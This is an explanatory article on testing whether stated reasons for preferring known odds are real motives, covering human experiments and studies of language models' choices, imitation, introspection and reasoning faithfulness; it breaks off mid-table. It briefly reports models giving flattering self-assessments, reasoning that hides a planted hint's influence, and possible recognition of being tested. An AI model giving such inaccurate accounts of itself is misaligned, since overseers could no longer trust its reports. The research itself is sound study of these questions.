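If the ratings identify the reasons people act on, the people who rate a motive highly should change their choices most when a researcher removes it. Suppose 400 people choose between urns in front of an experimenter and then fill in the form. Half rate the statement about nobody finding out highly, and half give it a low rating. A week later, all of them choose between a known urn with 45 winning balls in 100 and a new unknown urn. A random half of each group chooses in front of the experimenter, and the rest choose in secret.

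The table gives three possible results, as the share of people who choose the known urn. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented result | High rating, watched | High rating, in secret | Low rating, watched | Low rating, in secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

In result A, secrecy lowers the share choosing the known urn by 30 percentage points among people who gave a high rating and by 5 points among the rest. The ratings would then have identified the people who chose the known urn to avoid being judged. That motive would not explain all of the aversion, since 30% of those with high ratings still give up five winning balls for known odds in secret.

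In result B, people with high ratings choose the known urn more often, but secrecy has the same 15-point effect on people with high and low ratings. Being judged by others affects choices, but the ratings don't show which people it affects. A researcher who had only the ratings and the choices people made while watched would see the same figures as in result A, and could wrongly conclude that the people with high ratings were the ones who act on this motive.

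In result C, secrecy does not change what people choose. They may have endorsed a reason that played no part in their choice, or they may have had a second reason that was enough by itself. The experimenter would also need to check that people believed their choice was secret.

The check needs a large sample. With 100 people in each of the four cells, the 25-point difference between the two drops in result A has a margin of error of about 19 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

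Filling in the form might change the later choices. A person who has written that she wouldn't mind which urn she used in secret may act accordingly, just to be consistent. To test for this, the researchers could have another group make the choices without seeing the form. In result A, secrecy lowers the share by 17.5 points on average across the two groups of raters. If the drop is about as large among people who never saw the form, the form probably didn't cause it.

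Trautmann and colleagues came close to running this check with their questionnaire on fear of negative evaluation. But nobody in that experiment chose in secret, so it can't show whether secrecy would have changed choices more among the fearful people than among the others.

Researchers can check the other statements in similar ways. They can give people the separate ticket, or offer an unknown urn with between 50 and 60 winning balls against a known one with 50. They can't remove a worst-case rule, because it isn't a motive, but they can change the worst case. Suppose the known urn holds 40 winning balls, and the researchers narrow the unknown urn's range from 0 to 100 down to 45 to 55, keeping the midpoint at 50. People who say they compare lowest chances should reject the unknown urn at first and then accept it, and should switch more often than people who say they don't.

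## What language models choose

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers can give a model Ellsberg's problem as a written question and repeat it hundreds of times, in separate sessions with no memory of earlier answers. The answers may vary because the model picks each word partly at random. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the picks are.

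### Almost always the known urn

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave a two-urn question to downloadable models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Some of these models can write out reasoning before they answer. In the paper's example, each urn holds 50 balls. The known urn has 25 red and 25 black, the unknown urn has an unspecified mix, and a red ball from either wins $30. The researchers varied the prize and listed the urns in random order.

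Most of the models took the known urn nearly every time, and Tak and colleagues call this far stronger than typical human ambiguity aversion. One version of Olmo3-7B chose mostly by the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem neutral. Qwen3-8B behaved erratically, and its choices changed when the researchers switched its thinking on or off.

In this test, both urns paid the same prize, and someone with no reason to favour either colour would expect an even chance of winning from each, so choosing the known urn never meant accepting a lower expected payoff. The question also fixed red as the winning colour, so a model that treated red as less likely than black in the unknown urn, or allowed for a trick, could prefer the known urn without being inconsistent. The example question required a reply with the text of one option, so the model couldn't answer that the urns were equally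 good, although other questions in the same study allowed the answer "Indifferent".

Tie-breaking is a bigger problem with language models than in experiments on people. If 100 indifferent people have to pick an urn, some will probably pick each one, but a single indifferent model asked 100 times may pick the same urn every time. A model that picks the known urn 99% of the time might switch for one extra cent, so the rate measures how consistently it chooses that urn, not how much money it would give up for it.

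Another result in the study makes tie-breaking plausible. When Qwen3-4B was thinking, it chose between sure amounts and gambles with stated odds almost entirely by their average payoff. Its choices switched sharply where the averages were equal, even though the options never differed by more than about 15%. If such a model treats red and black as equally likely, the two urns have the same average payoff, and its usual rule doesn't settle the choice. A known urn with 23 red balls in 50 would pay 8% less on average. If the model had only been breaking a tie, that difference should be enough to make it switch to the unknown urn.

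The researchers also tried to make the models sad, because sadness seems to reduce ambiguity aversion in people. They either told a model to act sad or added a pattern associated with sadness to the numbers it computes internally. Adding the pattern made Qwen3-4B and the thinking version of Olmo3-7B choose the known urn less often, as sad people seem to. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the known urn somewhat more often.

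This is weak evidence that the models have an attitude to ambiguity that sadness can change. Anything that makes answers more random will pull a rate near 100% down towards 50%, which looks like a move towards neutrality. Steering Qwen3-4B towards an emotion also made its other choices slightly less consistent, so randomness could explain some of the drop.

### Finding a language model's matching probability

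Making the known urn gradually worse would show how much a model gives up for known odds. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same method to study vague words. It tested seven models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model chose between two chances of winning the same amount of money, one stated as a number and the other described only by an expression such as "likely" or "doubtful". The researchers varied the numerical chance to find the point where the model picked each option half the time.

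Suppose a model picks the stated chance in 30% of trials when it is 40%, and in 80% of trials when it is 50%. A straight line between these two results crosses the halfway mark at

40 + 10 × (50 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 44%.

When a bet's odds are described with a vague word, this figure reflects both the probability the model assigns to the word and how the model treats vagueness. People take "likely" to mean about 80%. A model that matches it to 70% may assign the word a lower probability than people do, or it may assign the same probability but value the bet less because the word is vague.

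Ellsberg's urn avoids the difficulty because researchers can ask about both colours. Matching probabilities of 44% for red and 56% for black reflect a belief by the model that black is more likely, but no single belief about the mix can explain 44% for both.

The method works only if a model's choices respond to the odds. If researchers randomise the order of the options, a model that always takes the first one will pick the known urn half the time, whatever its chance of winning, so it has no meaningful matching probability. Wang and colleagues found that replacing numbers with vague expressions made choices less consistent. An unknown urn might have the same effect, and researchers would need many answers at each step to distinguish aversion from noise.

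GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were also told to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values. An urn experiment should be run both with and without this ban. If a model chooses a slightly worse urn with known odds only when it is told not to calculate, the choice would look more like a mistake than a preference for known odds.

### Repeating what people chose

A language model might choose the known urn because it is simply repeating the answer that usually follows the question in its training text. That text probably includes Ellsberg's problem, reports of experiments on it and textbook summaries of people's preference for the known urn. People are much less likely to choose the known urn for this reason.

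The models' choices are more uniform than people's, possibly because the models repeat the most typical answer in textbooks. In Ellsberg's case, about 61% of the participants in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues chose the known bag, as did about 70% in the studies by Fox and colleagues. Textbooks summarize such a majority as "people prefer the known urn", and a model that gives the most typical answer will say this nearly every time. However, textbooks also say that the preference violates Savage's axioms, so a model could equally well repeat the critics' view that the urns are equally good.

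Models may also treat a question about preferences as a test with an expected answer. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't receive money and that the user might be testing it, and it considered answering "Indifferent". It also wrote that in such questions "the expected answer is B because it's more money", and it chose B, the $30. This text may not show what produced the answer, but an urn question could prompt similar reasoning about what the user expects.

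A choice that began as imitation can still express a preference. A child may start drinking tea because her parents do, and keep drinking it after they stop. The imitation explanation matters here only if it claims that the model's choice still depends on what people are supposed to choose.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested for this kind of dependence by telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B how people had chosen and then asking the models to choose. None of the questions involved an unknown urn.

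The first study used two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas, described as equal in value. In some sessions, the model read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with similar examples using larger amounts. In others, it read the reverse. The model then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

When the sure amount was 10, the same value as the lottery, 37.5% of sessions followed people's taste by taking the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, 17% of sessions still did so, although it meant giving up half the value.

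In the second study, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This is not evidence that people prefer Tenits as a currency, because anyone who values the two currencies equally would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits, and GPT-4o's replies attributed a preference for the chosen currency to people in every session. The effect was 0.72 standard deviations, roughly as large as in the first study, for which the paper gives 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another.

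The remaining studies were about loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models could accept or reject coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of $2 to $7. Before choosing, they read about an invented experiment in which most people had either rejected a toss with a possible loss of $5 or accepted one with a possible loss of $6. Qwen gave losses 1.74 times the weight of gains after reading about the rejections and about 0.94 times after reading about the acceptances. GPT-4o's figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants in the invented experiment from 43 to 10,583 made no clear difference.

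In other sessions, the models read the abstract of a real review of research on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighted losses at 1.79 after a review that reported a human average of 1.96, at 1.04 after one that reported 1.07, and at 1.09 without any review. But the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following instructions rather than copying people. The currency studies are better evidence because researchers asked the models for their own preferences and gave no such instruction.

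### What imitation would mean for the urns

Ellsberg's usual question resembles the currency choice in which the sure amount was 10, because both options are worth the same on average. Copying people therefore doesn't lower the average payoff, and Yechiam and Tarabeih found the most copying in the currency studies for this choice. The pattern for losses was less consistent. The reports affected GPT-4o most when the loss was $5 and the gain $6, but when GPT-4o evaluated all the coin tosses together, the reports had an effect only when the loss and the gain were equal. Imitation could therefore lead models to choose the known urn almost unanimously, as long as that urn is worth no less on average than the other.

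A model that gives up two or three winning balls for known odds may still be imitating people. In 17% of sessions, models followed people's taste even when that option was worth half as much.

These experiments also include the report of people's behaviour in the question. If a model copies that report, this does not show that it is repeating something from its training when the question contains no report. Researchers could test for both kinds of copying by varying the report and the wording separately.

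Suppose the known urn holds 49 winning balls in 100, and the model can choose its colour for the unknown urn. Another version offers the same bet on two trays of seedlings that will flower pink or white, without mentioning urns, balls or unknown odds. The table shows what each account predicts a model will choose if it otherwise goes by average payoff.

| Question | Copies a report it has just read | Repeats the familiar answer to Ellsberg's problem | Prefers known odds whatever people choose |
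|---|---|---|---|
| Urns, no report | Unknown | Known | Known |
| Urns, "most people took the known urn" | Known | Known | Known |
| Seedlings, no report | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

A capable model may still recognise Ellsberg's problem when it is reworded to be about seedlings. Researchers could write many such versions and check whether models choose known odds less often as the wording moves further from Ellsberg's.

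A version of the second currency study would help detect shallow copying. The question could include a report that people preferred a known urn with 60 winning balls in 100 to an unknown urn. Someone who doesn't mind ambiguity would choose the same way, so the report is no evidence that people dislike unknown odds. If the report still makes a model more likely to take the 49-ball urn, the model is copying the kind of urn people chose and missing why they might have chosen it.

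Bets with a low chance of winning could show whether a model copies textbook accounts or people's actual choices. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, people leaned towards the unknown bag when the known bag offered only a 10% chance of winning. Textbooks give this result less prominence than the original paradox, so a model that repeats the textbook summary should still avoid the unknown bag at these odds, while one that reproduces people's choices should favour it.

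### More capable models and human-like choices

If models chose the known urn because they reasoned badly, more capable models should choose it less often. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence against this in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. They took questions from classic experiments, in a tradition they trace back to Ellsberg, and put them to older and newer models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

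On ten questions about beliefs, such as how to learn from evidence, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models gave more humanlike answers, which broke the rules of expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one.

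These totals cover several kinds of preference, so they can't show how any of the models treats unknown odds. Six questions are also few. But the opposite trends suggest that a model can get better at reasoning about probability and still choose more like a person. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. If so, imitation would come partly from people's ratings of the model's answers, not only from the texts it was trained on.

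The researchers also told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, which made their answers somewhat more rational. Researchers could give the same instruction before an urn question, but a switch to the unknown urn would be hard to interpret. The model might have corrected a mistake, or it might only be playing the investor and would choose the known urn again without the instruction. A better way to test whether the preference is a mistake would be to explain why the unknown urn is as good as the known one and leave the model free to choose.

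### Separating carelessness from aversion

Because a model's answers vary, researchers need to know how much of a pattern is noise. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a way to measure how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. Let η be the expected utility of an option, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The probability that the agent chooses option *r* is

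P(*r*) = e^(αη_*r*) / Σ e^(αη_*j*),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer. This formula is called a *softmax*, and α measures the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. If α is zero, the agent picks at random. As α grows, the agent picks the best option more and more reliably. With two options worth 0.5 and 0.4, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time if α is 10 and 99% of the time if α is 50.

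The researcher sees only the agent's choices and has to estimate α together with the agent's beliefs and utilities. Beliefs and utilities are hard to tell apart because they affect choices only through expected utility. Suppose the prizes range from $0 to $3 and a bet pays either $2 or nothing. An agent that gives the $2 a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 0.64 values the bet at 0.32, and so does an agent that gives the $2 a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 0.8. Both agents will make the same choices about this bet.

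Bets with stated odds should solve this problem, because the researcher already knows the probabilities and can work out the utilities. Helzner proves that a sufficiently varied set of such bets does so in principle. But in simulations of realistic size, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with choices at stated odds narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

He then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At each of five temperatures, each model made 300 choices among urn gambles that paid up to $3, some with clear odds and some with ambiguous ones. GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest, so its choices followed expected utility less closely as they became more random. Claude's α showed no clear trend, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall.

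Helzner explains that the method can't test for ambiguity aversion, even though the study uses urn gambles. Suppose an agent has a matching probability of 0.40 for red and 0.40 for black. The method can describe this agent as highly sensitive to expected utility and pessimistic about both bets, giving each a 0.40 chance of winning. Ellsberg's argument rules this out because the probabilities of red and black must add up to one, but Helzner's method doesn't impose that requirement. It estimates beliefs about each gamble from a description the language model wrote, and it can fit almost any pattern of beliefs across the gambles.

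Ambiguity aversion can therefore show up as pessimism. Any part of it that pessimistic beliefs can't reproduce shows up as a lower α, as if the agent had been careless. Helzner suggests a formula with a separate parameter for the attitude to ambiguity, such as a version of the maxmin rule. Requiring the probabilities of complementary bets to add up to one would also help.

A simpler approach is to look at how a model's choices change as the known urn holds fewer winning balls. The halfway point, where the model picks each urn equally often, measures the aversion, and the steepness of the switch measures the noise. A noisy model with no ambiguity aversion will switch gradually, but its halfway point will still be near 50 winning balls in 100, whichever colour wins.

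### Ends and means in other choices

Two other projects, neither about ambiguity, have tried to find out whether language models treat things as ends or as means. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. The models were told to maximise points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with its severity given in the question on a scale from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time.

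If a model is averse to a penalty, it should give up the extra point more often as the penalty gets worse. Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each level of severity for each of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward. In 23 combinations, the choices varied significantly with severity. Five combinations (10.4%) met a stricter standard for coherence according to the abstract, but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. The researchers found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

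The lack of a trade-off does not show that a model's preferences are incoherent. A model that always takes the three points may have no preference against being shut down, or may treat the penalty as part of a story and follow the instruction to score. An urn experiment would face the same problem, because a model that never gives up a winning ball for known odds may have a stable preference for winning.

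The researchers also applied the familiar test of removing an end, by varying whether the round was the last one or the game continued. A model that avoids shutdown only to score in later rounds has no reason to avoid it in the last round. The results were puzzling and did not fit a model that was purely planning ahead. They also do not show that the models wanted to avoid the penalties for their own sake, because unstable choices can shift with the wording of a question.

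The same change could be useful with urns, though it would work differently. Known odds may help an agent plan for later rounds, a benefit that disappears in the last round. But when more rounds remain, the agent also has a reason to try the unknown urn, because each draw provides information about its mix.

Suppose the unknown urn holds 100 balls, of which either 20 or 80 are red, with equal probability, and the model may bet on either colour in each of two rounds. If it draws from this urn first, it has an even chance of winning. If it then bets on the colour it drew and uses the same urn again, it wins the second round with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Over the two rounds it wins 1.18 prizes on average, compared with 1.00 if it uses a 50:50 urn both times.

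A model that chooses the known urn only to break ties should start with the unknown urn if it understands the game. If it starts with the known urn, it gives up part of a prize, and researchers can raise or lower that loss by changing the number of rounds. They should first check that the model can work out what an early draw from the unknown urn is worth.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors tested whether the value a language model puts on a state follows from where that state leads. If a state matters only as a means, its value should be the average value of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a traveler values catching a flight at 1 and missing it at 0, and the early train gives her a 90% chance of catching it. If she cares only about the flight, she should value taking the train at 0.9. If she values it at 0.95,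 she must like something else about the train or think it gives her better than a 90% chance.

The same calculation could apply to bets. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a ticket for an urn with 50 winning balls in 100 should be worth 0.5. The calculation does not work directly for a ticket on an urn with an unknown mix, because the probability of winning is unknown. A model that values this ticket at 0.4 may just be pessimistic about the mix.

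A ticket for an urn with between 50 and 60 winning balls out of 100 solves this problem. Whatever the model believes about the mix, the chance of winning is at least 0.5. If the model still values the ticket at 0.4, at least 0.1 of the shortfall can't come from the value of winning and losing. A worst-case rule can't explain that part either, since the worst case is 0.5.

The model might prefer known odds for their own sake, or it might have misunderstood the ticket. It might also expect some further consequence, such as a user complaining that it picked a bet without knowing the odds. Researchers could test for that by stating in each ticket's description that nobody will complain, and checking whether the shortfall disappears.

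## Testing a language model's justification

A language model that chooses the known urn can nearly always give a reason for its choice. As with people, that reason can be fluent and sensible without being what led to the choice. Researchers have compared models' stated reasons with their choices in medicine, shopping, quizzes and moral dilemmas. None of these experiments involves an unknown urn, but their methods and pitfalls apply here too.

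### Costs that models state and costs that their choices imply

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied how models weigh different kinds of medical error. A model read about a patient and stated the probability that the patient had a condition. Separately, it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then worked out which penalties for the possible outcomes would best explain the model's choices, given its stated probabilities.

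Suppose a model assigns a patient a 20% chance of being ill, and assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 0.9 to a deferral. If a missed illness has a loss of 3, ruling out the illness has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, so the model should rule it out. If a missed illness has a loss of 10, ruling it out has an expected loss of 2, so the model should diagnose it. If the model's stated loss for a missed illness is 10 but it rules out the illness, the stated loss is a poor description of its choices.

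Yamin and colleagues asked each model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched those that each set of costs implied.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for particular patients | Costs fitted to its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
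| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The comparison favours the fitted error penalties, because the researchers chose them to match these same decisions. The error penalties Llama stated for particular patients did almost as well. But those GPT-5 stated with minimal thinking matched its decisions less often than picking one of the three options at random would have. All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm.

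In another version, the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the question. This gave the model no new medical information, yet it changed the trade-offs its choices implied. Some models that had deferred almost every time became more decisive. This looks a little like a preference for known odds, but the number might also just have prompted the models to calculate.

An instruction such as "you don't mind being judged" may not remove the motive it names. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probabilities, the model's implied costs changed too. The correlation between the predicted and actual benefits of doing so was −0.26 when they assumed that only the model's beliefs would change, and 0.75 when they allowed for the change in implied costs. When they specified the costs to use, models usually moved in the right direction, but GPT-5 moved in the wrong one in 12.5%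 of settings with high thinking and 25% with minimal thinking.

### Reporting preferences that researchers have trained in

Nobody knows a model's true costs in these medical decisions, so the researchers had to estimate them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem by training preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They gave each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes. The models were trained on 50 choices by each character but never shown the weights. Common sense could not predict the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

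In some fresh sessions, the models made new choices for each character, and in others they reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the same models before any training had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports for half of the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences they had not been trained to have. For GPT-4o, that correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

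A model can have a preference for some time before it can report that preference. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family. In an early version of the largest model, choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the model's reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After further training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose in line with the intended preferences but never to report accurately.

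Atkinson and colleagues also scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. A test like this could help show whether a report draws on the same information as the choice, even when nobody can check the report directly.

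A model can report a decision accurately without observing itself make it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues may have drawn on stored self-knowledge. Similarly, a woman can report that she is left-handed without watching which hand she uses. Singh and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for introspection. A report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the question alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just be affected by them.

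Stored self-knowledge would be enough to find out whether a model has a lasting preference for known odds, but it would be weaker evidence about why the model made a particular choice. Even an accurate report that the model gives known odds a weight of 60 out of 100 doesn't show whether it values them as an end or as a means.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another stated reason to examine. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions that influence.

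*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, models that used planted hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning. So if a model's reasoning about an urn never mentions what the user might think, that is only weak evidence that the user's opinion had no influence.

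*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports from earlier work that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. When it doesn't, the model may settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning anyway. Choosing between an urn with even odds and one with unknown odds takes little thought, so the written reasoning may have little influence on the choice. The two-ball bet requires some calculation, so the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer.

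Hints test only for causes that researchers have planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of behaviour that arose by itself. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was describing a short computer function that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors. Researchers can test any reason a model gives in the same way, by changing what the model says mattered and asking again.

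Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested complaints about missing information. The urn case is similar, because a model that rejects the unknown urn will often object that the odds weren't stated. Small models answered a question by choosing from several candidates with short profiles, then named what was missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. Rastogi then added either a sentence that supplied the missing fact or an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

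With three models and four candidates, supplying the fact moved choices to the rejected candidate more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant with three other models, or with the original models and six candidates. In the test with six candidates, an irrelevant sentence also drew more choices when it was added to the candidate a model had complained about than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned. Adding text to an option can therefore change a choice. About 32% of the specific complaints were about facts that the profile already contained.

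An urn experiment needs the same precaution. If a model switches urns after researchers add the unknown urn's odds, they should check that it doesn't also switch when they instead add a sentence about where somebody bought the urn.

### Explanations as a guide to other choices

A good explanation should also help an observer to predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether each of two patients had heart disease. Other models predicted the answer to the second question, with and without the explanation that the model had given for its answer to the first. The researchers measured the benefit as

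(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the explanation has produced 0.04/0.20, or 20%, of the possible improvement. The models' explanations produced between 11% and 37%. But much of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer, the benefit fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

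Between 5% and 15% of a model's explanations misled every predictor. Explanations helped most with diabetes and least with moral dilemmas, where the benefit was 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the principle it cited could not have been enough to produce its first choice. A model that cites a principle about known odds could mislead in the same way.

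In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found even less self-knowledge when models predicted their own behaviour. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The models estimated, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer on various subjects if a user objected. The average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better with their behaviour (0.28), as did the average of what other models said about themselves (0.35). Asking models about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. They put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

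The two studies set different tasks, and explaining a decision about one patient may be easier for a model than predicting how often it will give in to pressure across many subjects. Still, both suggest that much of a model's account of itself is what any well-informed model would give. If a model's stated reason for a choice is that it values known odds for their own sake, researchers should ask it what AI systems in general value, and ask other models the same questions. The stated reason is informative about that particular model only if it differs from these answers and fits the model's choices better than they do.

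### Adapting the human tests to a model

These results suggest that researchers should treat a model's justification as a hypothesis and test it against the model's choices. They can combine the tests used on people as follows.

1. Put a price on the known option. The researchers lower the number of winning balls in the known urn until the model picks each urn half the time. For later tests, they use a number at which it takes the known urn about 80% of the time. A rate near 100% could hide a real weakening of the preference.
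2. Replace the urns with unfamiliar objects. Two crates might each hold 100 lamps, which glow blue or green when somebody switches them on. The model picks a colour and a crate, and wins if a randomly drawn lamp glows that colour. If it gave up eight winning balls for the known urn but gives up nothing for the known crate, it was probably repeating a familiar answer about urns.
3. Remove each suspected end, using sentences like those in the table below. Each sentence needs a control version of the same length that says something irrelevant about the crate. The researchers also combine the sentences, because either of two motives may be enough to sustain the preference.
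4. Offer a bet in which avoiding ambiguity cannot help. The known crate holds 50 blue lamps, the unknown one holds between 50 and 60, and blue wins. In a separate session, the researchers ask for the smallest number of winning lamps that the unknown crate could hold, to check that the model understands the bet.
5. Have the model rate possible reasons in separate sessions, on a form like the one for people. In some sessions it rates them before choosing, in others after choosing, and in others without choosing at all. If it gives different ratings after a choice, it may be fitting its reasons to the choice it has just made.
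6. Compare the ratings with the effects of removing each end.

| Suspected end | What the researchers add to the question |
|---|---|
| A guaranteed chance of winning | The model already holds a separate ticket with an even chance of the same prize. |
| Protection from cheating | Somebody packed the crate last year, before anyone had planned a bet. |
| Avoiding judgement | A program will record only the prize, and nobody will see which crate the model chose. |
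| Avoiding regret | Nobody will ever learn how many lamps of each colour the crate held. |
| Saving effort | The average chance of winning with either crate is 50%, so there is nothing to work out. |

The sentence about effort would also correct a model that had miscalculated its chances, so a model that switches after reading it could have been saving effort or have made a mistake.

Suppose a model takes the known crate in 80% of sessions and the results, which are invented, look like this.

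| Reason | Average rating, from 0 to 6 | Share choosing the known crate with the control sentence | Share after removing the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed chance of winning | 5.2 | 80% | 77% |
| Avoiding judgement | 0.8 | 79% | 45% |
| Avoiding regret | 2.1 | 81% | 79% |

The model's stated reason for its preference is a guaranteed chance, but securing that chance in another way hardly changes its choices. Telling the model that nobody will see its choices changes them a great deal, although it gave almost no weight to avoiding judgement. Avoiding judgement therefore seems to explain at least much of the preference. Three or even five reasons are too few to show how well the ratings work in general, so the researchers would repeat the comparison with other objects and other models.

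### Easier and harder than testing people

Each person in the DVD experiment took part in only one version, but a model can face both the public and private versions hundreds of times, in fresh sessions, without one choice influencing the next. With one sentence for each of five suspected ends, there are 32 combinations of sentences to include or leave out. Testing them all on people would take a very large sample, but testing them on a model, with 200 sessions per combination, takes only 6,400 short sessions.

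Repetition also makes the measurements precise. If the share choosing the known crate falls from 80% to 50%, with 400 sessions in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. But this precision applies only to the exact wording used. Karvonen and colleagues mention that trivial changes to a prompt can change the name of a story's hero from "Sarah" to "Anna" for no apparent reason. Dividing the 400 sessions among 40 wordings, with ten sessions each, is therefore better than using a single wording.

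It is harder to give a model something to lose. A person who pays 50 cents extra for a card goes home with less money, but a model that gives up points in an imaginary bet may lose nothing it cares about. Researchers could instead put the choice inside a task the model is already doing, such as a choice between a search tool that finds the right document half the time and a new tool with no track record. If the model usually works hard to complete such tasks, choosing a tool that makes success less likely would be stronger evidence than giving up imaginary points. Researchers would still be assuming that the model wants to succeed.

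A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs of this. The assurance that nobody will see a choice is then hard to believe, and in an experiment it is usually false. Some people who had kept their favourite film secret still thought the experimenter could guess it, and a model might likewise keep choosing as if somebody were watching. Researchers can ask the model in a separate session whether anyone is likely to see the choice, but it may not answer candidly.

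### Combining the evidence

None of these tests can identify a terminal preference on its own, but researchers can combine the results using probabilities. Suppose a model's aversion to unknown odds has three possible explanations, which seem equally likely at the start. The model may want known odds for their own sake (terminal), want them as a means (instrumental) or be copying what people are known to choose (imitated). The table gives an invented probability of each result under each explanation.

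| Result | Terminal | Instrumental | Imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps its preference after the researchers remove the end | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
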